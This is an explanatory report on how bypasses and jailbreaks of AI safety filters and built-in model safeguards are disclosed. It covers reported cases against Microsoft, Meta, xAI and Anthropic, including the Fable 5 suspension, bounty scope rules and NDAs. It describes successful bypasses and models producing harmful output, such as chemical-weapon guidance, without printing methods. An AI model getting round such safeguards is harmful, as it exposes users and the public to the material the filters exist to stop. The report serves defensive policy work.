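# Disclosure norms for jailbreaks and bypasses in third-party AI safety products

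## What is a bypass of an AI safety product, and how are software flaws normally disclosed?

An AI safety product is software that screens an AI model's inputs, outputs, or both, and blocks material it classifies as harmful or as an attack. Companies that build assistants on language models add such products because models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes comply anyway. The product is third-party when its maker neither developed the model nor runs the application. Researchers keep finding ways to bypass these products, and those who report a bypass mostly follow a software security practice called coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately, wait for a fix, and then publish. Whether this practice suits bypasses depends largely on how the products work.

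### From a score to a decision

Most safety products are built around a classifier, a program trained on examples of harmless and harmful text to give a score to any piece of text it receives. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the documentation for a small classifier that companies can download and run themselves, lists example scores of 0.001 for a friendly greeting and 1.000 for an openly malicious instruction. The application blocks text that scores at or above a threshold and passes the rest to the model (or, if the product screens outputs, to the user).

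The difficulty is choosing the threshold, because a lower one stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts. Vendors therefore report how many attacks a classifier catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. According to Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the first version of Prompt Guard caught 21.2% of the attacks in a private test set when the threshold let it wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts. At the same setting, the larger model of version 2 caught 97.5% and the smaller one 88.7%. An application with 100,000 harmless prompts a day would still block 1,000 of them at this setting, and raising the threshold to block fewer would also catch fewer attacks. Meta also warns on the card that adversaries may develop attacks specifically to get past the classifier. Catch rates on a fixed set of previously collected attacks don't measure how well it would stop those.

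Some products grade the severity of text instead of giving a single verdict. Microsoft's *Harm categories* describes a scale from 0 to 7 for each of four kinds of content (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). Customers can also get a coarser version with four steps. For text models on one of its hosting services, Microsoft filters content of medium severity or higher by default.

### Three places to put the filter

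Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety is the standard example of a hosted service. Microsoft had renamed it Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane by August 2026, but the older name is still the familiar one. In its model-hosting platform, Microsoft runs both the user's prompt and the model's answer through a set of classifiers. Some grade harmful content, and others give a yes or no on whether the prompt is a jailbreak attempt. Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* explains that customers can also use the service with open-source models and other companies' models, and they can choose whether to block content or merely flag it. The classifiers run mainly on Microsoft's machines, so Microsoft can change them without customers having to do anything. Microsoft also offers versions that run on a customer's own premises or devices, according to its *Azure AI Content Safety*.

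Meta, by contrast, publishes its Prompt Guard classifier for companies to download, and it has no control over a copy once a company has it. Meta tells developers to move to version 2, but the listing for the first version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, still showed 4,494,080 downloads in September 2026. That counter covers only the previous 30 days, according to a Hugging Face forum thread, *Model download statistics*. Automated systems can fetch the same file repeatedly, so the figure is not a count of companies, but it does show that an old classifier stays in circulation long after its maker has replaced it.

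The third arrangement is a safeguard that the model's own developer builds in. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic developed for its Claude models. A very small classifier checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger second stage, which makes the final decision. In a trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

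Such safeguards are not third-party products, but the evidence about them is still useful here because both use a trained classifier, a score and a threshold, with the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. However, Anthropic's first stage uses the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes text), which the maker of an outside filter usually can't access. Anthropic also owns both the model and the filter, so it can change either one, and a finder has only one company to tell.

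For these reasons, the failures of built-in safeguards are better evidence about third-party products than their successes are. Cunningham and colleagues write that "no defenses are perfectly robust", and if that holds for a system tested this heavily, it very probably holds for a downloadable classifier with 22 million parameters. But their 1,700 hours of testing are no evidence about a product that nobody has tested in the same way.

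### Jailbreak, bypass, injection, bug

Suppose a company runs a chatbot behind a third-party filter, and someone gets the chatbot to produce instructions it should have withheld. The filter failed to block the material, and any repeatable method of causing that failure is a bypass. The model also complied with a request its developer had trained it to refuse, and the prompting method that achieved this is a jailbreak. Either can occur without the other. The model may refuse a request that a bypass gets past the filter, and the filter may block a jailbreak that works on the bare model. The distinction determines who should get the report, since the filter's vendor cannot retrain the model and the model's developer cannot adjust the filter.

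The word "repeatable" matters because classifiers make mistakes all day long and everyone who uses them expects it. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, use the spam filter to make the point. A report that the filter missed one email is of little use to anyone, and even thousands of missed emails may call for no more than some extra training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy procedure for getting past the filter at will. (They allow for exceptions: some failures are so unacceptable to a developer that a single instance is enough.)

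Whether a miss counts as a bypass also depends on what the product was meant to catch and whether it was switched on. Prompt Guard 2 flags text that explicitly tries to override a model's earlier instructions, and Meta states that it does so regardless of whether the text is harmful. It can therefore let through a harmful question in plain words and still be working as intended. Microsoft's jailbreak classifier is optional, so if an attack gets through because the customer had switched it off, Microsoft has nothing to fix.

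Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, although products often screen for both. The attacker plants instructions in material that the model will process on someone else's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the user is typically the victim. Vendors use the term differently. Meta treats jailbreaks and prompt injections as separate categories, while Microsoft's *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* (2025) classifies jailbreak attempts as "direct" prompt injection and planted instructions as "indirect" prompt injection. The two companies may well interpret a report headed "prompt injection" differently.

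A safety product is also ordinary software with ordinary bugs, such as a coding mistake that might let one customer read another customer's text. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), flaws in a machine-learning model are harder to pin down than flaws in conventional code because data shapes the model, while a programmer's logic shapes the code. A coding mistake has a faulty line to find and correct, and existing disclosure rules readily apply to it, but a bypass usually has no such line.

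Whether a bypass counts as a vulnerability depends on the definition. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and vendors handle reports, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy" (quoted in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, 2021). This includes bypasses, because a company that installs a filter has such a policy and a bypass violates it. Cattell and colleagues take a narrower definition from the CVE Program, which runs the public numbering of software flaws. It requires harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, and a filter that wrongly passes a paragraph of text meets that requirement less clearly.

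### Who is involved, and what they want

One application can involve many parties. Microsoft says the insurer AXA built its internal assistant, Secure GPT, on OpenAI models accessed through Microsoft's cloud, and relies on both Microsoft's content filters and its own security layer. AXA is the deployer, OpenAI is the model developer, Microsoft is the filter vendor, and the people who type into the assistant are the users. Someone outside these four groups who discovered a way past the filter would be the finder.

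Finders want different things: a fix, credit, money, a publication, or assurance that nobody will sue them. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* gives this variety of motives as one reason people now prefer the term "coordinated disclosure" to the older "responsible disclosure". Disclosure involves at least two sides with their own interests, and they have to reach an agreement.

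Vendors want time before a bypass is disclosed, and often prefer secrecy. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* lists protecting trade secrets and fear of bad press among their reasons. The model developer wants to hear about any bypass that also works on the model without the filter, but may never hear of it if the report goes only to the filter's vendor. A deployer mostly wants warning early enough to respond, for example by lowering a threshold or adding a second filter. Users, who are the least involved in disclosure, need to know whether they can rely on the application, and they seldom know which filter it uses.

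### How software flaws are normally disclosed

In an invented but typical case, a researcher discovers that a malformed file makes version 4.1 of a PDF reader run an attacker's code. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other organisations, from the US, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK, published a guide to what should happen next, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. The steps below follow that guide except where another source is named.

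1. **Private report.** The finder writes to the vendor through the channel that the vendor's published policy names, with a summary or a demonstration of the flaw. A good policy includes a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action over research done in good faith.
2. **Acknowledgement.** The vendor replies within a stated time; CISA suggests two to three business days. Its staff then reproduce the problem and judge how serious it is.
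3. **Embargo.** Both sides keep the flaw to themselves while the vendor works. They can renegotiate the period, but CISA cautions that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak.
4. **Patch.** The vendor corrects the code, lets the finder check the correction, and looks for the same mistake elsewhere in the product.
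5. **Identifier.** The flaw gets a CVE identifier, a public reference number that lets everyone be sure they are discussing the same problem. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities issue these, and the vendor is often one of them.
6. **Public advisory.** The vendor publishes the flaw, its severity and the remedy where anyone can read them. Deployers install version 4.2.

When a vendor does not answer, or several vendors have the same flaw, a coordinator can receive the report and bring the parties together. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* describes this role, which CERT/CC often fills. It has begun to do so for AI as well. In July 2026, Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) announced that FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws, would pass reports to CERT/CC, whose experts review them and, where they see grounds, arrange disclosure with the companies concerned.

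CISA also asks vendors to avoid silent fixes, in which the vendor repairs a flaw and never mentions it. Customers of the PDF reader are slow to install an update if they don't know about the danger. Customers of a hosted filter have nothing to install, so a silent fix protects them just as well as an announced one. But they don't learn that the filter had a flaw, or for how long, and they would need to know both to go back and check what came through.

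Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between two older positions. Under non-disclosure, the finder and the vendor tell nobody and hope no attacker finds the flaw. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, often with working attack code and sometimes without contacting the vendor first. Another compromise is for the vendor to inform only its own customers, which CERT/CC considers sufficient when there are few users and the vendor reaches all of them.

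The classic defence of full disclosure is *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier. He argues that a flaw harms the vendor's customers far more than it harms the vendor, so the vendor treats it as a public relations problem and, left alone, will not spend money on fixing it. By his account, companies ignored private reports and dismissed vague public warnings as "theoretical" until researchers began to publish complete details. On this view, private notice works only because the vendor knows the researcher may publish. Schneier was a partisan in the dispute, but his point about incentives is hard to rebut. His argument also assumes that a vendor under enough pressure can produce a repair, which nobody had much reason to question in 2007.

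### What the sequence takes for granted

The first of the four assumptions behind the ordinary disclosure sequence is that a fix exists, as it does for the PDF reader. Cattell and colleagues point out that fixing a flaw in a machine-learning model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or even redefining its purpose, none of which resembles correcting a line of code. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, are more hopeful and write that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. Both can be right, because a vendor may be able to stop the reported method fairly quickly but leave close variants of it working. The embargo would then end with only a partial fix, which is less than the ordinary sequence is meant to deliver.

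The sequence also depends on someone being responsible for the flaw. One company wrote the PDF reader and can repair it. If the same bypass works on several vendors' filters, each vendor can adjust its own classifier, but none is responsible for the weakness the classifiers share, and the finder has to decide how many companies to tell in confidence.

In limited disclosure, the public learns that a flaw exists but not how to exploit it. This relies on the description of the flaw revealing little about how to exploit it. For example, "A malformed file can run code in version 4.1" is enough to make a deployer update, but leaves an attacker with considerable work to do. A bypass can be much harder to describe safely, because the method may consist of a way of writing, and a sentence that describes it accurately may give an attacker most of what they need.

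Finally, an advisory has to list the affected versions. Cattell and colleagues note that users of a hosted model generally cannot see which version they are using, and that outsiders cannot reproduce a flaw after it is fixed. Downloadable classifiers do have version numbers, but these identify a product's behavior less precisely than they would for a PDF reader. Meta recommends that companies train Prompt Guard further on text from their own applications, and each company picks its own threshold, so the same bypass may work against one company's deployment of version 2 and fail against another's.

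## What happened when bypasses were reported?

In February 2024 Mindgard, a British company that sells automated security testing of AI systems, found that it could get harmful text past Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. Its reports to Microsoft are among the best documented for any third-party safety product. According to Mindgard's *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, on 4 March the company sent Microsoft a written report about the filter that grades harmful content, and Microsoft acknowledged it three days later. On 6 June Mindgard filed a second report, about Prompt Shield, the classifier that looks for jailbreak attempts. Microsoft closed the disclosure on 18 June, rated the problem moderate in severity and said fixes would arrive in later updates.

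Mindgard's timeline also gives 18 June as the date of public disclosure. But Hackread's *Azure AI Vulnerabilities Allowed Attacks to Bypass Moderation Safeguards* reported that Mindgard shared the details only in October, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Security vulnerabilities detected in Microsoft’s Azure AI system filters* (2024) published the announcement on 29 October, 239 days after the first report. By then Microsoft had deployed what Mindgard calls "stronger mitigations". SecurityInfoWatch describes these as either fixes or improvements in detection, so some of the methods probably still worked some of the time.

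The wait gave Microsoft time to act, although the mitigations may have been in place well before October, since Mindgard doesn't give a more precise date. Deployers benefited less, because the advice in Mindgard's post to consider adding other moderation tools would have been just as useful to them in March.

Microsoft and Mindgard never agreed on how much the finding mattered. Microsoft told the trade publication CSO that the behaviour affected only a small number of prompts and stayed within the user's own session, so it put no other user at risk. In the same article, *Security researchers circumvent Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety*, Mindgard's chief executive, Peter Garraghan, pointed out that Microsoft's own security response centre had classified the findings as vulnerabilities. He argued that a filter people can repeatably bypass does not work as its maker claims.

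Microsoft's position was at least consistent with the guidance it had published on 4 June 2024, two weeks before it closed the case. Microsoft (2024) argued that severity should depend on the consequences of the whole event, not on the jailbreak technique itself. That rule is sensible for someone who can see the consequences, but a filter vendor often can't, because its customers decide what the filter protects. The same bypass may be a nuisance in a chatbot but serious in a system that publishes text or takes actions. The claim about a "small number of prompts" is also hard to reconcile with Mindgard's tests, in which Prompt Shield's detection rate fell from 89% to 7%. However, Mindgard picked the jailbreak prompts used in those tests, and ordinary traffic contains few such prompts.

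### Three reports to Meta

Some coverage of the Azure case, and parts of Mindgard's post, call Microsoft's classifier "Prompt Guard". That is the name of Meta's downloadable classifier, which has a separate disclosure history.

The history starts in July 2024, when the AI security company Robust Intelligence reported a bypass of the first version of Meta's PromptGuard classifier to Meta. Aman Priyanshu, a researcher at the company, had found the bypass, which succeeded 99.8% of the time, according to SC Media's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*. In the same week as the report, someone opened an issue about the bypass on the public GitHub page for Meta's Llama models. Priyanshu published a blog post on Monday 29 July, at most a week after the private report, but the GitHub issue had already made even that short period of confidentiality largely pointless.

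The press covered the bypass at once. OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed*, an entry in an AI incident database, lists articles from 29 July to 1 August. According to its summary of a 30 July article, mitigation efforts were already under way. Robust Intelligence is now part of Cisco, which hosts a version of the post with an added, undated statement that Meta "acknowledged the issue and fixed it". Whatever the fix was, it could protect only the companies that downloaded new files.

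Mindgard made the second report. According to its *Meta Prompt Guard Guardrail Evasion* (2025), it told Meta on 11 March 2025 and published on 13 March. Mindgard lists no reply or fix, and two days would hardly have been enough for Meta to retrain a classifier and check the result.

Mindgard withheld details for almost eight months in Microsoft's case and two days in Meta's. It gives no reason in its entry, but a difference between the products may explain the gap. Anyone can download Meta's Prompt Guard and attack it in private without limit, and a very effective bypass had been public since the previous summer. Silence would therefore have kept less from attackers than it did with a hosted service, where Microsoft can at least watch the traffic. Mindgard may also have expected little from Meta.

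The third report came from a prospective customer. Trendyol, a large Turkish online retailer, wanted to build language models into its developers' tools, so its security team tested LlamaFirewall, a free Meta toolkit that combines Prompt Guard with a scanner for insecure code. Half of the 100 attacks got through. Cyber Security News' *Meta’s Llama Firewall Bypassed Using Prompt Injection Vulnerability* reports that Trendyol told Meta on 5 May 2025. Meta acknowledged and reviewed the report, then closed it on 3 June as "informative" without paying a bounty. The published accounts mention no fix. Trendyol's findings were public by 13 July, when a student blog, Claremont Graduate University's *When the Firewall Fails* (2025), discussed them.

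The label "informative" may mean only that Trendyol's report fell outside the bounty rules, not that Meta considered the finding trivial. A blogger who writes as rizi85 published Meta's reply to him in a different case, about the safeguards of a Meta model. Meta told him that reports on ways around a model's safeguards do not qualify for a reward, and that it was closing his report as informative for that reason. The timing was similar to that of Trendyol's case, with a first reply in a few days and the closure after a month. If Meta applied the same rule to Trendyol's report, the label does not show whether its engineers thought the finding was correct or went on to use it.

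Trendyol had also reported one of its findings to Google, which closed the report as a duplicate, presumably because someone else had already reported the same weakness. If so, at least two parties outside Google knew of it before Trendyol published anything.

### Reports to model developers

The reports that follow concern model developers' built-in safeguards, which ought to be easier to correct than a third-party filter.

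In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI to report a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that he used the email address that xAI's bug bounty programme gives for problems with its models, and attached screenshots of several dangerous answers. The screenshots included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. In August 2026, he and Gleave published the report without the jailbreak method.

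This is only the finder's account. xAI may have fixed the problem without telling him, but he can't tell whether it did. A finder who gets no reply has no promised fix to wait for and no agreed date to hold the company to.

The company, now SpaceXAI, handled a later report little better. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the firm Adversa, found a flaw that let an attacker steal personal information from users of the company's assistant, Grok. The company learned of the flaw in June 2026. On 20 August, seven to eleven weeks later, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails* (2026), drawing on an Ars Technica report, described Grok as still leaking data. The victims were people other than the attacker, so Microsoft's argument about the user's own session would not have excused the delay.

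Other developers do respond. OpenAI patched a bypass of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, a restricted setting, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, published on 6 November 2026. Vendors of other kinds of products can also be slow to fix flaws. In July 2026 Mindgard went public with an unfixed flaw in Cursor, which is an AI code editor and not a safety product. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* calls it "the vulnerability nobody seems interested in fixing", and its subtitle presents full disclosure as the only protection left. Some reports of bypasses probably go unanswered because of the ordinary neglect that Schneier complained of in 2007, which a better theory of bypasses would not fix.

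### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon made the most consequential report of a bypass so far. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners.

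Within days, researchers at Amazon had a way to bypass those classifiers. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic". The exact day is not public. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that no outsider has established why Amazon was testing the safeguards. Up to this point, the case looked like ordinary coordinated disclosure.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about something else. According to Herrera and Nolan, he mentioned the finding, the officials urged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, and he did so the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes the approach sound more deliberate. It says Amazon called officials that night to share its report, and at least five other companies also called that evening and the next morning.

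Accounts of what happened on 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

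The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after being unavailable to the public for 19 days. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, took no further part in the negotiations between the company and the government, according to Herrera and Nolan.

### Was it a serious jailbreak?

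Anthropic bases its case on a comparison with weaker models. It tested whether other models could find the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones did, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one instance Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic gave that task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. An attacker who used Amazon's method on Fable 5 would thus have gained only what other available models could already provide.

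Anthropic also argues that Amazon's method got through only the outer margin of its safeguards. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who begins to get past them reaches routine work before anything dangerous.

Katie Moussouris went further and denied that the behaviour was a bypass at all. She runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports, and she co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic privately sent her Amazon's report and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers had made the kind of defensive requests that security teams need an AI model to carry out, and that trying to block them would only make the model worse at defence. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of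 line" with the contents of the report.

Officials disagreed, maintaining that the method unlocked dangerous capabilities. One told Axios that other companies' models did not pose a comparable threat because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's attitude and said the suspension would never have happened if the company had "moved to fix or pause access".

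Anthropic focused on how little had come through the safeguard, while the officials focused on the model behind it, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. If a few researchers could find a bypass within days, a more determined attacker might get more out of the model. The comparison with weaker models cannot rule that out, since it covers only the output in Amazon's report. But the officials have published no evidence that anyone did get more, and Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the capabilities that set Mythos apart.

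On the published evidence, the finding was a minor bypass. The method was repeatable and got past classifiers set to stop exactly that kind of request, and Anthropic calls it a bypass. Moussouris's denial makes more sense as a criticism of where Anthropic had set the classifiers. Her warning about the downsides of a fix proved partly right, because Anthropic concedes that the new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often.

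However, nearly all of this evidence comes through Anthropic, which weakens it. The company ran the model comparison and chose the reviewer, Moussouris, who believed when she wrote her post that she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic mentioned only that Fable 5 had identified minor, already known vulnerabilities; it first mentioned the exploit code in its 30 June account. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report. Their letter is therefore much weaker evidence of what Amazon found than of what other models can do, for which it is good evidence. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* also mentions a second researcher's report, about which less is known.

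The choice of Moussouris as reviewer became part of the dispute. Kahn writes that an unnamed source quoted by Axios said the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement may have inflamed matters. A reviewer whom both sides had accepted beforehand would have been harder to dismiss. There was also no agreed scale for rating the finding. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting one afterwards.

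### The cases side by side

The table counts days from the first report to the vendor. The figure is a range where a source gives only a month, and an upper limit where it gives only a latest possible date. "Publication" means the day the finding became public, with or without its method. Published accounts of these cases mention no CVE identifier, but the Azure report has an entry in AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities (AVID's *Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety Guardrail Evasion* (2026)).

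| Case | Days to reply | Days to mitigation | Days to publication | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindgard to Microsoft, harmful-content filter (March 2024) | 3 | at most 239, partial | 239 | Microsoft case number; AVID entry |
| Mindgard to Microsoft, Prompt Shield (June 2024) | at most 12 | at most 145, partial | 145 | Microsoft case number |
| Robust Intelligence to Meta, Prompt Guard (July 2024) | undated | undated | 1–7 | none reported |
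| Mindgard to Meta, Prompt Guard (March 2025) | none listed | none listed | 2 | none reported |
| Trendyol to Meta, LlamaFirewall (May 2025) | undated; closed after 29 | none reported | at most 69 | none reported |
| Barton-Cooper to xAI (October 2025) | automated reply only | none known | 276–306, without the method | none reported |
| Adversa to xAI, Grok (June 2026) | not reported | still working after 51–80 | at most 51–80 | none reported |
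| Amazon to Anthropic, Fable 5 (June 2026) | not reported | about 20 | 1–3, without the full report | none reported |

The eight cases in the table are too few to average, and they are not a fair sample because a case enters the record only when somebody publishes it. Finders who gave up after an automated reply or signed a nondisclosure agreement are mostly missing. Barton-Cooper's case is known only because he co-wrote an article about the problem. Including the missing cases would probably make vendors look less responsive. But some good responses also go unrecorded, because nobody has a reason to write about a vendor that fixes a bypass within a week and thanks the finder privately.

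Many of the finders also have something to sell. Mindgard ends its post on the Azure bypasses by inviting readers to try its testing platform, and Robust Intelligence was in the same business. Such companies gain from publishing and from making the failure look serious. This gives little reason to doubt their dates, which the vendor could easily contradict, but some reason to be cautious about their success rates, because they choose the test prompts. Vendors can also have a product to promote. When Microsoft discovered a jailbreak in 2024 that worked on several companies' models, it told the other developers privately and then named its own product, Prompt Shields, as the way to block it on Microsoft's platform. Trendyol is the clearest exception in the table, since it only wanted a filter for its own use.

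Meta's three rows need the same caution, because outsiders can test its classifier on their own machines without breaking a hosted platform's terms of service. The table includes no makers of closed commercial filters, but this is not evidence that their products are harder to bypass or that they respond to reports.

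## Do vendors accept bypass reports, and on what terms?

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. More than a third have no public channel for reporting security flaws. Few mention jailbreaks in their policies, and most of these vendors refuse to treat them as vulnerabilities.

The researchers took their vendors from the market research firm Gartner's lists for nine categories of AI product. For each vendor, they searched security.txt files (where websites publish their security contacts), the main bug bounty platforms and the web, then checked the company's own site. They found policies or contact details for 168 vendors and neither for the other 96 (36%). About 40% of all vendors ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, and another 16% accepted reports under a published policy without paying.

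Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI-specific flaws. Leaving them out doesn't mean a vendor will refuse reports about them. Cursor's policy did not mention them, but the company has patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code. Seven vendors explicitly rejected all reports about AI. Model developers did better than average, with 8% having no reporting channel and 48% mentioning AI flaws.

The study covers the period up to August 2025. It defines AI vendors as makers of models, generative applications and training infrastructure, and does not report on safety products separately. Some companies in the sample, including Microsoft, sell filters, but the percentages describe the AI industry in general, and filter vendors may differ.

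### Jailbreaks in scope lists

A disclosure policy usually includes a scope list of the kinds of flaw the vendor will and won't consider. Piao and colleagues counted how often vendors put each kind of AI flaw in or out of scope. The table gives seven of their eighteen categories.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
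| Adversarial example (an input altered so that a model misjudges it) | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

A filter bypass could fall under several of these headings. It resembles an adversarial example because the classifier misjudges an input, and four out of five vendors accept adversarial examples. If the finder calls the same bypass a jailbreak, eight out of eleven vendors refuse it. The counts are too small for precise odds, but a finder would probably do better to describe the classifier's error than the harmful output.

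The most common reason vendors gave for excluding an AI flaw was that it had no demonstrable impact, cited by eight vendors. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the result wasn't reliably reproducible. Only two said they had no way to patch the flaw.

Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that complete mitigation may be infeasible. Microsoft used the first argument against Mindgard.

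Google has kept to this position in its newer programme for AI flaws. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the top reward goes to attacks that change a victim's account or data, and that jailbreaks are out of scope. Google says a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", and asks people to report these through its in-product feedback tools instead.

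Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. One was a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which produced no acknowledgement. Another was a form for reporting unlawful content, which came with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither let them describe a method rather than a single bad answer. The July 2026 guide from CISA and its partner agencies recommends keeping vulnerability reports out of customer support channels, where staff may overlook or undervalue them, a weakness that a thumbs-down button shares.

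Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also exclude harmful uses of an AI product that other tools already make possible, such as getting an answer that is available online. Anthropic used much the same test of added harm when it compared Fable 5 with weaker models. The test suits model developers better than filter vendors, because a filter vendor's customer may want its chatbot to withhold text even if anyone can find it elsewhere.

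Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks too, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. SpaceXAI refers finders to the safety address that sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, but the program excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts planted prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent if they work at least half the time. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Even a serious bypass would be unlikely to meet the remediation condition if it had no complete fix.

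The bounty has paid out little. A 2026 forum post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, counted six rewarded reports and an average recent payment of $250, the programme's minimum. The post gives robust systems as the most likely explanation, but also suggests that few researchers knew of the programme or that OpenAI interpreted the rules narrowly.

### Paid bounties and their secrecy terms

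OpenAI and Anthropic pay for one class of jailbreak, universal jailbreaks that draw out dangerous biological information. Both run these bounties privately and require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

In July 2026, OpenAI made its temporary biological bounty programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) if OpenAI accepts them. In the earlier campaign, the NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*).

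Anthropic pays up to $35,000, according to the same forum post. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the company's rule that participants may not disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without express consent. Anthropic also restricts entry. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), which announced a predecessor of this bounty, explained that the programme was invite-only so that the company could respond quickly to submissions.

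A working jailbreak of this kind could help someone make a weapon, and the model's answers may remain dangerous even after the company has blocked the method. That justifies withholding the prompts and the answers, but it doesn't explain why a finder should need permission to tell anyone that a jailbreak existed, or that the company took four months to block it.

The agreements also make it harder to warn other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is legally unclear whether a participant whose jailbreak works on several vendors' models may tell anyone except the vendor running the bounty. They propose a narrower agreement that would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let participants describe their work in general terms once the vendor has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. Participants could also notify governments and other affected vendors. This seems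 to suit the danger better than a blanket NDA or no NDA.

Anthropic has already gone further for cybersecurity by opening a programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5's cyber safeguards after it restored the model. The programme doesn't pay for reports, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit without an NDA, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other vendors.

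They attribute the difference to external pressure, since Anthropic needed to show the government a credible process after the June suspension. The timing supports this explanation. Anthropic may also have considered that security researchers are used to publishing and that defenders can use much of what a cyber jailbreak produces. The programme shows that a developer can accept jailbreak reports without requiring reporters to keep them confidential permanently.

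Anthropic also published a detailed account of what the Fable 5 classifiers should stop. For example, they should block ransomware and exploit development, but not all searches for software vulnerabilities. A finder can check a result against this account before reporting it, and the finder and Anthropic can start from it if they disagree about whether the result was a bypass.

### The policies of filter vendors

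HiddenLayer, an AI security company, sells AI Detection & Response, which looks for attacks on AI models. Its *Responsible disclosure policy* lists the product as in scope but does not mention missed detections. A bug that exposed customers' data would clearly qualify, but someone who finds a repeatable way past the detector has to guess whether HiddenLayer would consider it a vulnerability.

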